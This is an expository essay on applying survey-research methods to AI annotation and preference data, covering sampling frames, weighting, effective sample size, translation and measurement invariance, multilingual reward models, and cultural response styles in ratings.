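Survey researchers first define the population they want to describe, such as all adults in Brazil. They then need a sampling frame, the list or pool from which they can draw people. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out some of the population. *TED-On* (2019) points out that this error exists before anyone draws a sample. Nonresponse adds further error when people in the frame decline to take part.

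A crowdwork platform with tasks in English is a poor sampling frame for Brazil. If Brazilians who read English and do paid tasks online are less religious than other Brazilians, Carla's secular answer will look more popular than it is, however many such workers the developer hires. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that crowdworkers don't represent even the regions where platforms recruit them. Many datasets aren't designed to cover the world. Of the ten sets of ratings that Hu and Collier examined, seven came entirely or mostly from raters in the United States or North America.

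In a probability sample, everyone in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection. *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (2026) used a probability-based panel whose frame covers over 97% of US households. In a quota sample, the recruiter sets targets, such as 50 women under 30, and fills them with whoever volunteers. The sample then matches the population on those traits, but the women who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

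Even a sample described as nationally representative matches the country's population only on certain traits. For the 15,000 people Zhang and colleagues surveyed, these were age, gender, education and region, plus race in the United States. Matching on these traits doesn't guarantee that the sample has the same share of religious people as the population.

Even in probability samples, most of the people selected don't take part. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports on three surveys that drew on panels recruited from lists of addresses. Between 61% and 90% of invited panelists responded, but the response rates were 3% to 7% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out.

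### Why a bigger sample may not help

A large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for a skewed pool. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high. The third survey was off by about 4 points, though it had only about 1,000 people per round. It drew them from an address-based panel that gave internet access to members without it.

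Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of people who answered, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true answers. The crucial term is $\rho$, the correlation between taking part and the answer a person would give. With 250,000 respondents out of roughly 255 million adults, the square root is about 32, and $\sigma$ is about 0.5. A correlation of just 0.01 then produces an error of about 16 points.

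By this measure, the Facebook survey was no more accurate in April 2021 than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Vaccine uptake is unusual because survey estimates can be checked against an official count. No such count exists for how many Brazilians prefer that a model give a grieving user a religious answer, so a similar error in preference data could easily go unnoticed.

### What weighting can repair

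Weighting gives more influence to people from groups that the sample underrepresents. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

If 80 of 100 annotators have a degree, compared with 40% of the population, those with degrees get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the others get 0.6/0.2 = 3. If 30% of annotators with degrees and 60% of those without call a comment offensive, the unweighted share is 36% and the weighted share is 48%.

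This correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people now carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.5^2 + 20 \times 3^2} = 50$$

The developer has paid 100 annotators for the precision of 50.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this method to model training by duplicating the labels of underrepresented annotators. In its experiments, models trained on skewed annotator pools performed worse, and duplicating labels made their predicted probabilities more accurate for offensive language. The hate speech results were harder to judge because there were few examples.

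Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who didn't. Facebook Research's *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (2020) describes one adjustment for nonresponse and another for coverage, but the weights didn't include education. After weighting, 21% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. The Census Bureau survey did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still off by 14 points.

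Annotation has the same problem. People without degrees who do online work in English may differ from most people without degrees. And if the pool contains no Brazilians who speak only Portuguese, weighting can't make up for their absence. The usual margin of error assumes random selection, so it doesn't apply to volunteers, as *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) acknowledges about its own weighted sample.

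### Many ratings from few people

A dataset can also look larger than it is because the same people supply many of the ratings. If a strict annotator supplies 30 ratings, all of them will tend to be high, so they reveal less about the population than one rating from each of 30 people.

With $k$ people who each give $m$ ratings, the effective number of ratings for estimating a population average is

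$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two ratings by the same person, after allowing for how severe the items are. In D3CODE it is about 0.28. The table uses 0.3:

| People | Ratings per person | Total ratings | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 309 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 331 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,875 |

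Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 100 people adds almost no information about the population. Spreading the original 3,000 ratings over 1,000 people instead of 100 gives six times as much information. Using fewer people loses less information when the aim is to compare two items that the same people rated, because each person's strictness affects both ratings and largely cancels out.

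Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar problem in tests that compare AI models. They resampled human ratings to simulate two models and made one worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. When they ignored who had given which rating in a toxicity dataset, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When they kept each batch of comments together with the people who had rated it, they needed 2,500. A developer who ignores who gave each rating could announce an improvement that a different group of annotators wouldn't confirm.

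The same issue arises with countries within zones. D3CODE has thousands of raters but only 21 countries, spread over six zones. DICES-990 has two countries, so its "zone" effect is only a difference between raters in India and the United States. Saakyan and colleagues' model has a term for each rater but none for each country, so it treats people from the same country as independent evidence about the whole zone. Adding Indian raters would improve the estimate for India, but it wouldn't show whether the rest of the zone agrees.

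### Is country a fair measure of culture?

A country's place on the map does not show the wide range of values that Zhang and colleagues found within each country, or the differences between regions. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map can reinforce stereotypes about developing countries, and that one quadrant can combine places as different as the Confucian and Orthodox European zones.

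Bravansky and colleagues argue that people's values depend on the situation and on the AI system they are using, so a general survey can't show what someone wants from, say, a medical chatbot. They would instead ask people about the particular use.

Saakyan and colleagues reply that country is a necessary and practical starting point, because current datasets don't record raters' cultural identity, and collecting individual values is costly and hard to scale. They recommend using the country of birth or longest residence, since someone who moved recently may not share local values. In DIVE, zones predicted ratings when they were based on country of birth but not when they were based on nationality.

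That is a reasonable defense of recruiting by country. A developer must decide where to advertise before anyone fills in a questionnaire, and recruiting in several value quadrants is better than hiring only in the United States.

PRISM gives weaker support for using country to explain why people disagree. Cultural zones predicted safety ratings, but countries' scores on the cultural map's two value axes did not. The zones in that dataset differed in something those axes don't capture, which could have been religion, politics, the kinds of conversations people had, or how they used the rating scale.

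## Does a translated task measure the same preference?

When Brazilian and French annotators rate the same comments, a developer can tell whether a harsh rating comes from a strict annotator or a severe comment. But French annotators who read a translation are rating a different text, so a gap between the two countries' ratings may come from the wording.

### Four parts of a task that need translating

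Take the English word "helpful", which covers both practical use and kindness. The usual French translation is *utile*, which is closer to "useful". The word could appear in any of the four parts of an annotation task:

| Part of the task | English | French | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose the more helpful answer | Choisissez la réponse la plus utile | Practical advice gains over comfort |
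| Rating label | Fairly helpful | Assez utile | *Assez* can also mean "enough", so the label may sound more positive |
| User's prompt | What's a helpful thing to say to a grieving friend? | Que dire d'utile à un ami en deuil ? | The user seems to want something more practical |
| Candidate answer | I hope this is helpful to you | J'espère que cela vous sera utile | A friendly closing line turns formal, because the translator had to choose between *vous* and *tu* |

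A poor translation of the instruction or the labels can bias a whole dataset, because they apply to every item. A badly translated prompt or answer usually spoils only the item it appears in.

Translation is somewhat less likely to distort comparisons than ratings. A simple choice between two answers needs no rating labels, and if both French answers sound equally formal, the formality mostly cancels out. It won't cancel out if one answer appealed mainly for its warmth and the other for its information.

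Instead of translating the answers, a developer could have a model write new ones in French. These would probably sound more natural, but annotators in the two countries would no longer be judging the same answers.

In their guidelines on survey translation, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) describe five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. Translators rendered the label "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers and made the countries harder to compare.

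### How survey researchers translate a question

Mohler and colleagues recommend a team method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). According to *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020), two translators first work independently, then meet with a reviewer to reconcile their versions. An adjudicator makes the final decisions. The team then tests the questionnaire on people from the target population. It also documents its choices so that later researchers can see why a question is worded as it is.

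The European Social Survey writes its questions in British English and uses TRAPD to translate them into every language that at least 5% of a country's population speak as their first language. Some words are still hard to translate. Mohler and colleagues describe a translation that used a technical word meaning "phytotherapy" for "herbal remedies". An independent assessor accepted it as correct, but most respondents probably didn't know the word. Translators in another country needed two words for "employees" because the literal translation covered only people with administrative jobs.

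Translation mistakes can also spread between countries. In 1985, a German mistranslation in the International Social Survey Programme made the answers to a question about demonstrations useless for comparison. Austria had reused the German text, so its answers couldn't be compared either.

The World Values Survey has had similar problems. Mohler and colleagues cite a newspaper report that many of its translated terms had different associations from the English ones, and that later changes to the translations made it impossible to track trends in some countries. AI researchers who use the Inglehart-Welzel axes also inherit any translation errors that remain in the survey.

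The Community Alignment team hired professionals for its translations, but that solves only part of this problem. Mohler and colleagues point out that a trained translator can't normally be expected to know how survey questions work, so they want survey experts in the same meeting.

### Why back-translation misses errors

Back-translation is a popular check. One person translates the text into French, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. Haavisto and Welsch (2024), in *Questionnaires for Everyone*, explain that the translators are meant to repeat this until the versions match, but note that two recent Finnish projects did not repeat it.

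A good translator can hide a problem in the French text by correcting it when translating back into English. Someone who reads *la réponse la plus utile* will naturally write "the most helpful answer". The English versions then match almost perfectly, even though French annotators still favor practical advice. A good French translation can also look wrong if someone translates it back too literally. Mohler and colleagues therefore advise researchers to examine the French text directly.

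Cognitive interviews can find problems that back-translation misses. An interviewer asks people from the target population what they think a question means and how they arrived at their answer. The Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines*, written for surveys on disability, stress the importance of these interviews for translated questions. In the grief example, Elise might explain that she would pick a list of support groups because it was the only answer she could use. The team would then know its instruction had narrowed the task.

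It may be too late to change the English by then. *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* (Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) describes advance translation, in which teams avoid this by translating a draft while its authors can still revise it. A developer who learned early that "helpful" was a problem could ask "Which answer would you rather receive?" in every language.

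Software can speed up some of this work. Haavisto and Welsch asked 20 Portuguese speakers to translate a short personality questionnaire with the help of machine translation and feedback from GPT-4. Their translations averaged 99.75 out of 100, compared with 97.56 for conventional translations into four other languages. But GPT-4 also did the scoring, and the researchers didn't test the translations on respondents. One participant had to correct a mistranslated item by hand, and the tool then suggested changing it back.

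Mohler and colleagues advised against machine translation without careful human review. Their doubts about the technology are out of date, since language models now translate far better than the systems of 2016. The case for pretesting hasn't changed much, though, because *utile* is a good translation of "helpful" and a better translator might well choose it too.

AI researchers sometimes do part of what survey researchers recommend. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in 12 Asian countries and territories who had answered Pew Research Center surveys. The public files contained the questions only in English, so the team hired crowdworkers to translate them again. Some questions had several translators, and a senior reviewer settled disputes. The models still read wording that the respondents had never seen, so the new translations could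 account for some of the measured gap between models and people.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

Even a carefully translated question may work differently in another language. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines treat survey questions as measuring instruments, whose properties must be comparable between countries. Researchers can test comparability statistically if they have several items that measure the same thing.

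Suppose we want to know how much people value warmth in a chatbot, so we ask each person to rate several warm answers. The standard model with one underlying factor is

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \epsilon_{ijg}$$

Here $x_{ijg}$ is the rating that person $i$ in language group $g$ gives item $j$. The factor $\eta_{ig}$ is how much that person values warmth, which nobody can observe directly. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how many points the rating rises when $\eta$ rises by 1, and the intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected rating from someone whose $\eta$ is 0. The last term, $\epsilon_{ijg}$, is the part of the rating that the other terms don't account for.

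Measurement invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in each language | What a developer can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure the factor | Only whether the factor has the same general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the factor relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average level of the factor |

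Suppose every loading is 1, but the intercepts are 3 in Portuguese and 2.6 in French because *utile* makes warm answers seem less relevant. A Brazilian and a French annotator who value warmth equally, with $\eta = 2$, will give ratings of 5 and 4.6.

Metric invariance holds here, so a developer can check whether age makes more difference to people's taste for warmth in Brazil than in France. The 0.4 points drop out when French annotators are compared with each other. But the developer can't conclude that Brazilians like warmth more. For any one item, the gap between the countries' average ratings is

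$$\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_F = (\tau_B - \tau_F) + \lambda(\bar{\eta}_B - \bar{\eta}_F)$$

and only scalar invariance makes the first bracket zero.

To test the levels of invariance, researchers fit the model several times. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between languages, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally force the intercepts to be equal too. If either constraint makes the model fit clearly worse, that level fails.

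This test can find a badly translated answer by comparing it with the other answers, but it can't detect a problem with the translated instruction that affects all of them equally. If the French instruction lowers the rating of every warm answer by 0.4, the data look exactly as they would if French people valued warmth a little less.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning if people from different groups answer it differently even when they are equal on what it measures. To test for this, a researcher could match French and Brazilian annotators who gave similar ratings to nine warm answers, then compare their ratings of a tenth warm answer. If the French annotators rate the tenth a full point lower, something about that item is different in French.

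A difference between the countries' overall averages wouldn't show that an item functions differently, because Brazilians may simply value warmth more. An item functions differently if its intercept or loading in the equation differs between the groups. A different intercept shifts everyone's rating by the same amount, while a different loading makes the shift depend on how much the person values warmth.

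The tenth answer might be flagged because it mentions a custom that is familiar in Brazil but strange in France, and no rewording would fix that. A native speaker has to read the item to tell whether the custom or the translation is the cause.

### What if full invariance is rarely met?

One objection is that this standard is too strict. Scalar invariance often fails when researchers compare many countries, and in a large sample even a trivial difference between intercepts can be statistically significant. If developers had to pass every test first, they could rarely compare countries.

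If only a few items work differently across languages, the researcher can use partial invariance. This means letting those items have their own loadings or intercepts in each language and comparing the countries using the rest. Two invariant items are usually considered the minimum, and more are better. The method works only if the researcher correctly identifies which items are invariant.

Another reply is approximate invariance, which lets every loading and intercept differ between languages but assumes that the differences are small and don't all point the same way. This suits a comparison of 20 countries better, since hardly any item will work identically in all of them. It doesn't help if most of the translations err in the same direction.

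These replies seem right to me as far as they go, because the size of the error matters more than whether a test is passed. If one of five items is 0.4 points off, the average of all five shifts by only 0.08. That would hardly affect a gap of a full point between two countries, but it could account for most of a gap of 0.1.

Lyberg and colleagues report that many survey researchers avoid testing for equivalence or test only some of their items. Many surveys also use a single question per concept to save money, which makes the one-factor test impossible.

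### Test questions that change in translation

The clearest AI evidence on differential item functioning comes from tests of what models know. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, treated about 100 language models as if they were students sitting an exam in several languages. They used item response theory, which in its simplest form gives the probability of a correct answer as

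$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for how capable model $i$ is, and $b_j$ for how hard question $j$ is. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second answer.

Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers first set a common scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then checked whether each of the other questions was harder or easier than its English original.

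On MGSM, a set of math problems, an average of 48% of the tested questions had shifted significantly. On Global MMLU, which covers academic subjects, the figure was 32%. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

Those are high rates for math problems, which should lose less in translation than almost anything else. In Global MMLU, science and medical questions also kept their order of difficulty better than questions on business, the humanities and other subjects. Translation presumably changes questions about grief or politeness even more.

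But Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A small model that has read little Swahili may misunderstand an uncommon word in a good translation that a Swahili speaker would follow easily. They measured model accuracy, so their result can't show how often a translation changes people's preferences.

Lin, Liu and Li found much smaller effects for Chinese in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026). Translating English questions into Chinese and back lowered three models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, though the margin of error extended almost to zero change. Rewriting translated questions in more natural Chinese helped with the clumsiest translations but not with the others. Two of the 228 questions they checked were completely different questions in Chinese and English.

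These results are also about accuracy, but Lin and colleagues cite a survey of multilingual benchmarks by Wu and colleagues that compared benchmarks with local people's judgments. The correlation was 0.47 for translated benchmarks and 0.68 for benchmarks written in the local language.

### English preferences in other languages

Developers have far more preference data in English than in any other language, so they often reuse it. They can translate the data, or train a reward model on English comparisons and hope that it works in other languages.

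Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tried the second approach. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had a language model write 64 answers to each. A reward model trained on English preferences scored the answers, and they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for each prompt as training data. They trained two models. An AI judge preferred one model's new answers to those of the original version in all seven languages, including English, with win rates between 54% and 58%. The same judge also preferred the new version of the other model in every language, but with a second judge its win rate fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English.

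To justify their choice of reward model, they tested it on M-RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers across 23 languages. It scored 88.2%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4o.

M-RewardBench is a translated version of the English benchmark RewardBench, so the better answer in Korean is whichever one was better in English. This is fine for a math problem, but for an answer about grief it assumes that Korean and English speakers have the same preference, which is what a developer would want to find out. A high score shows that the reward model applies much the same standard in every language, but Korean speakers might have a different one. The *CROCO* results have the same limitation, because they come entirely from benchmarks and AI judges.

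Translating the answers into English before scoring them can make matters worse. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, compared several ways of scoring answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French with a model trained on English preferences. They counted how often each agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. Averaged over the four languages, the results were:

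| How the answers were scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Answers translated into English, with the English prompt | 47% |
| Original answers, with the prompt in the same language | 56% |
| Original answers, with the English prompt | 65% |

The first method was no better than chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the answers. A language model did the translating, so a stronger model might distort them less. GPT-4o's judgments again substitute for those of people who speak these languages.

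### What native judgments added in CARE

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from native speakers instead. Its dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 31,700 answers written by people and language models. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit the expectations of people from that culture.

The team then trained four small models on pairs made from the best-rated and worst-rated answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on general preference data. Two of the general datasets were English ones with AI-generated preferences, translated into the other languages. The third, HelpSteer3, contained human preferences collected in Chinese and Japanese. The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 new questions per culture, with the best general dataset first and CARE second:

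| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 5.77 → 5.85 | 6.38 → 6.90 | 5.06 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.88 → 5.06 | 7.55 → 7.61 | 3.80 → 3.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.88 → 3.87 | 4.16 → 4.89 | 2.67 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.22 → 2.39 | 3.69 → 3.61 | 2.22 → 2.35 |

CARE did better in 10 of 12 cases and averaged about 0.2 points higher across all 12. Guo and colleagues stress that it used 3 to 17 times less data. That is true of the translated datasets in Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese ones were only slightly larger than CARE, and HelpSteer3 was smaller.

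The comparison also can't show that native judgments are better than translated ones, because the two datasets cover different topics. CARE's training questions are about the same cultures as the test, while the general data is about being truthful and helpful on any subject. A model may have improved simply by seeing more answers about Japanese customs. To isolate the effect of translation, the team would need people working in English and people working in Japanese to judge the same questions and answers.

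CARE contains human judgments, mostly from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. A second group rated a sample of the answers and agreed with them closely (Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.84 and 0.92). This suggests that many of the questions have answers most locals would recognize as right, so the dataset probably measures cultural knowledge more than differences in taste. GPT-4o scored the trained models, but its ratings correlated strongly with those of native annotators (0.93).

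### Testing annotators across languages

None of these AI studies tests whether annotators' preferences are the same across languages. Dhar and colleagues tested models, and CARE has no shared items to compare because its annotators mostly judged answers about their own culture in their own language. Community Alignment comes closer, with at least ten judgments on each of its shared prompts. Researchers could check its data for comparisons that function differently between two countries, provided that annotators in both saw the same answers in translation.

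An experiment with bilingual annotators would give stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of French-English bilinguals to do the task in English and the rest to do it in French. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance must come from the language of the task. Unlike the invariance test, the experiment would also detect an instruction that shifts the answers to every item. To reliably detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of people who prefer one answer in a single pair, researchers would need nearly 400 people per language, though they could use fewer to estimate the average shift over many pairs.

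Bilingual annotators may not be typical of either country, and the wording might not be the only reason their answers differ between languages. Lyberg and colleagues describe evidence that the language of an interview can evoke a particular cultural mindset and change how the same person responds. A bilingual annotator might really prefer a more formal answer when thinking in French.

A second, independent French translation would help distinguish these explanations. If the two French versions produce different votes, the wording matters. If their votes match but differ from the English votes, the cause is more likely to be the language itself, or a word such as *utile* that both translators chose. A team that follows TRAPD will already have two independent translations from its first step.

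## How do cultural response styles distort ratings?

Even with a perfect translation, two annotators can mean different things by a 4 out of 5. One gives a 4 to any decent answer, while another saves it for exceptional ones. Survey researchers call such a habit a response style, which Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, describe as a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question is about.

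Purely personal rating habits would mostly average out in a large group. A habit distorts comparisons between countries when it is common in one country and rarer in another.

### Habits that change a rating

| Habit | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent responding | Tends to agree or say yes | Says yes to "Is this answer safe?" and also to "Is this answer harmful?" |
| Extreme responding | Prefers the ends of the scale | Gives mostly 1s and 5s |
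| Midpoint responding | Prefers the middle of the scale | Gives mostly 3s |
| Social desirability | Gives the answer that looks good | Laughs at a rude joke, then rates it offensive |
| Reference-group effect | Judges against what is normal in their own society | Rates a polite answer as blunt because people nearby are even more polite |

Social desirability bias depends on the question, because an annotator has to know which answer looks good in order to favor it. Tellis and Chandrasekaran studied this bias, along with yea-saying and nay-saying, in international surveys in *Does Culture Matter?* (2010).

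These habits can create correlations between questions as well as shift averages. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, examined representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that health consciousness and ethnocentrism had a correlation of 0.28 in this study, though there is no obvious reason for the two to be related. After correction for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. The more plausible correlation between health and environmental consciousness fell from 0.33 to 0.15. If annotators who rate answers as warm also rate them as accurate, response styles may be the cause.

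### One opinion, two ways of using the scale

Suppose two groups of annotators rate how harmful five answers are, and agree completely about each one. The "wide" group uses the whole scale from 1 to 5. The "narrow" group stays between 2 and 4, and when an answer falls between two points, half the group rounds up and half rounds down.

| How harmful both groups think the answer is | Wide group's average | Narrow group's average | Average of both groups |
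|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Slightly | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Moderately | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Very | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Extremely | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Pooling the ratings keeps the five answers in the right order because the groups agree, but when they disagree, it favors the wide group. Suppose the wide group finds answer X extremely harmful and answer Y harmless, and the narrow group thinks the opposite. X gets a 5 and a 2, which average 3.5, while Y gets a 1 and a 4, which average 2.5. X is therefore rated more harmful, although the groups are the same size and equally convinced. The wide group has twice the influence because it spreads its ratings twice as far.

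A fixed cutoff gives different results for the two groups even when they agree. If "unsafe" means an average of 4 or more, the wide group flags two of the five answers and the narrow group flags one. If it means 2 or more, the wide group flags four and the narrow group flags all five, including the harmless one. The narrow group therefore looks lenient under the high cutoff and strict under the low one. Gordon and colleagues used a low cutoff in jury learning, where they called a comment toxic if it was rated 1 or higher on a scale of 0 to 4.

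Variance is also misleading. The wide group's average ratings of the five answers have a variance of 2 and the narrow group's have a variance of 0.5, so the narrow group seems to see much smaller differences between answers. In the pooled data, annotators appear to disagree about the extremely harmful answer, which gets 5s from one group and 4s from the other, but to agree perfectly about the moderately harmful one, which gets only 3s. A developer who used spread to find contested answers would pick the ones at the two ends of the scale, even though nobody disagrees about them.

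### What a culture coefficient contains

The same problem affects regressions that estimate how culture changes ratings, such as the multilevel model that Saakyan and colleagues fitted. Suppose a person's rating is $a + b$ times their real judgment $j$. Here $a$ shifts all of the person's ratings up or down, and $b$ sets how far they spread them. If everyone in a group shares the same habit, the gap between the wide and narrow groups' average ratings is

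$$\bar{y}_W - \bar{y}_N = (a_W + b_W\,\bar{j}_W) - (a_N + b_N\,\bar{j}_N)$$

The regression's culture coefficient estimates the whole gap between the two groups' ratings, so it can't by itself separate a group's values from its use of the scale. Adding a term for each rater doesn't solve this, because that term captures only how a person differs from others in the same group. Having both groups rate the same items doesn't solve it either.

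In the example, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1 for the wide group, while $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0.5 for the narrow group. If the dataset contains mostly mild material, with an average judgment of 2, the narrow group's ratings average 2.5, so it looks half a point stricter. If the material is mostly harmful, with an average judgment of 4, the narrow group looks half a point more lenient. In both datasets, the two groups make the same judgment of every item. The zone differences in D3CODE, 0.30 and 0.19 points, are smaller than these invented half-point gaps.

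A researcher can detect a difference in $b$ by checking whether the gap between the groups changes with how harmful the items are. A difference in $a$ is harder to interpret because it looks the same in the data as a real difference in values, as does the effect of a translated instruction that shifts every rating.

### How much do countries differ?

Researchers have repeatedly found national differences in response styles, though they disagree about the causes. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* compared representative samples from six European countries. Acquiescent and extreme responding were both more common in Greece, Italy and Spain than in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The ratings also did not match national consumer statistics or people's reports of their own behavior, which is good evidence that part of the difference between countries came from how people used the scale.

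Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, analyzed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries, using four cultural dimensions developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They found that extreme responding was more common in countries that scored high on power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and on masculinity (an emphasis on achievement and competition). Acquiescence was less common in countries that scored high on any of the four dimensions.

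Country characteristics seem to explain most of the variation between national averages in response style. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite one analysis in which these characteristics accounted for 63% of the variation in acquiescence and 75% in extreme responding. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, de Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008) studied 12,506 consumers in 26 countries and found that Hofstede's dimensions explained about 59% of the differences between countries in extreme responding. These percentages leave out differences between people in the same country, so they don't show that most of an annotator's style comes from their nationality.

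The direction of the effects is also uncertain. The comparison of six European countries linked extreme responding to low individualism, while de Jong and colleagues linked it to high individualism. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in style were not stable when the question format changed. A developer therefore can't take a correction for Brazil from a marketing survey and apply it to safety ratings.

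According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people who answer in a second language agree with statements less often, and choose the end points of a scale less and the middle more. The comments in D3CODE were all in English, so some of the differences between zones might come from annotators working in a foreign language.

### Judging against one's own society

The reference-group effect can hide a cultural difference or even reverse it. Heine, Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with height in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* If the average man is 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" in the first may call himself tall, while a man of 5'11" in the second may call himself short.

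Scholars widely describe East Asians as more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning more inclined to put the group's goals before their own. But of 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores, 42 pointed in that direction and 34 in the other, about what chance would produce. When Heine and colleagues showed one of these questionnaires to 14 professors who specialized in Japan, a majority judged, for every one of the 23 items, that Japanese and North Americans differ in the expected direction.

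They then varied whom people compared themselves with. The participants were 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered the questionnaire in its normal form, then while comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and with "most North Americans", in varying order. In the normal form, the expected pattern accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, it accounted for 31%. When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the pattern reversed.

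Naming the other country could invite stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also reanalyzed about 1,700 earlier questionnaires that mentioned no country. Canadians of European descent differed as expected from those of Asian descent, as did Japanese people who had spent time in the West from those who hadn't. Canadians, however, scored higher than Japanese people on both independence and interdependence. The researchers say they know of no other theory that predicts this, but a response style could explain it. Canadians would score higher on both scales if they agree more readily with any statement, or if Japanese people stay closer to the middle. The earlier experiment is harder to explain this way, because the same people changed their answers when the comparison changed.

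*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* provides further support. Behavioral and demographic indicators of a country's conscientiousness correlated strongly with perceptions of its national character, but not with how conscientious its people said they were. However, people may form those perceptions from the same visible behavior.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the idea that people rate themselves relative to their compatriots. If they used only that comparison, average self-rated social status should be unrelated to national wealth. But in three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated their status higher. The paper concludes that most people interpret the scale in the same absolute terms, whatever their country.

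That conclusion goes too far. The result rules out a reference-group effect strong enough to cancel the difference between rich and poor countries, but a weaker effect could still have shrunk it. Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by local norms. Wealth is also unusually easy to compare across borders. Someone in a poor country knows that other countries are richer, but an annotator in France may not know how blunt a chatbot's answer would sound in Japan.

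Most of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. Annotators rating how offensive a comment is may also judge it against the comments they usually see, but these studies didn't test that.

### Bias, or a way of communicating?

Some researchers object to treating response styles as contamination. *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) describes them as a communication filter through which some people amplify what they report and others moderate it. On this view, choosing 4 instead of 5 is like saying "not bad" instead of "fantastic", and correcting for response styles would remove real information about how a culture communicates.

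One study looked for response styles in answers to factual questions, such as how often someone reads a newspaper, from 152,514 adults in 22 countries. People who often chose "never" or "every day" on one set of questions also tended to do so on others. Countries where people gave more extreme answers to factual questions also tended to have more extreme answers about attitudes, with a correlation of 0.51 across 21 countries. The correlations were weaker for midpoint responding (0.38) and acquiescence (0.32), and neither was statistically significant.

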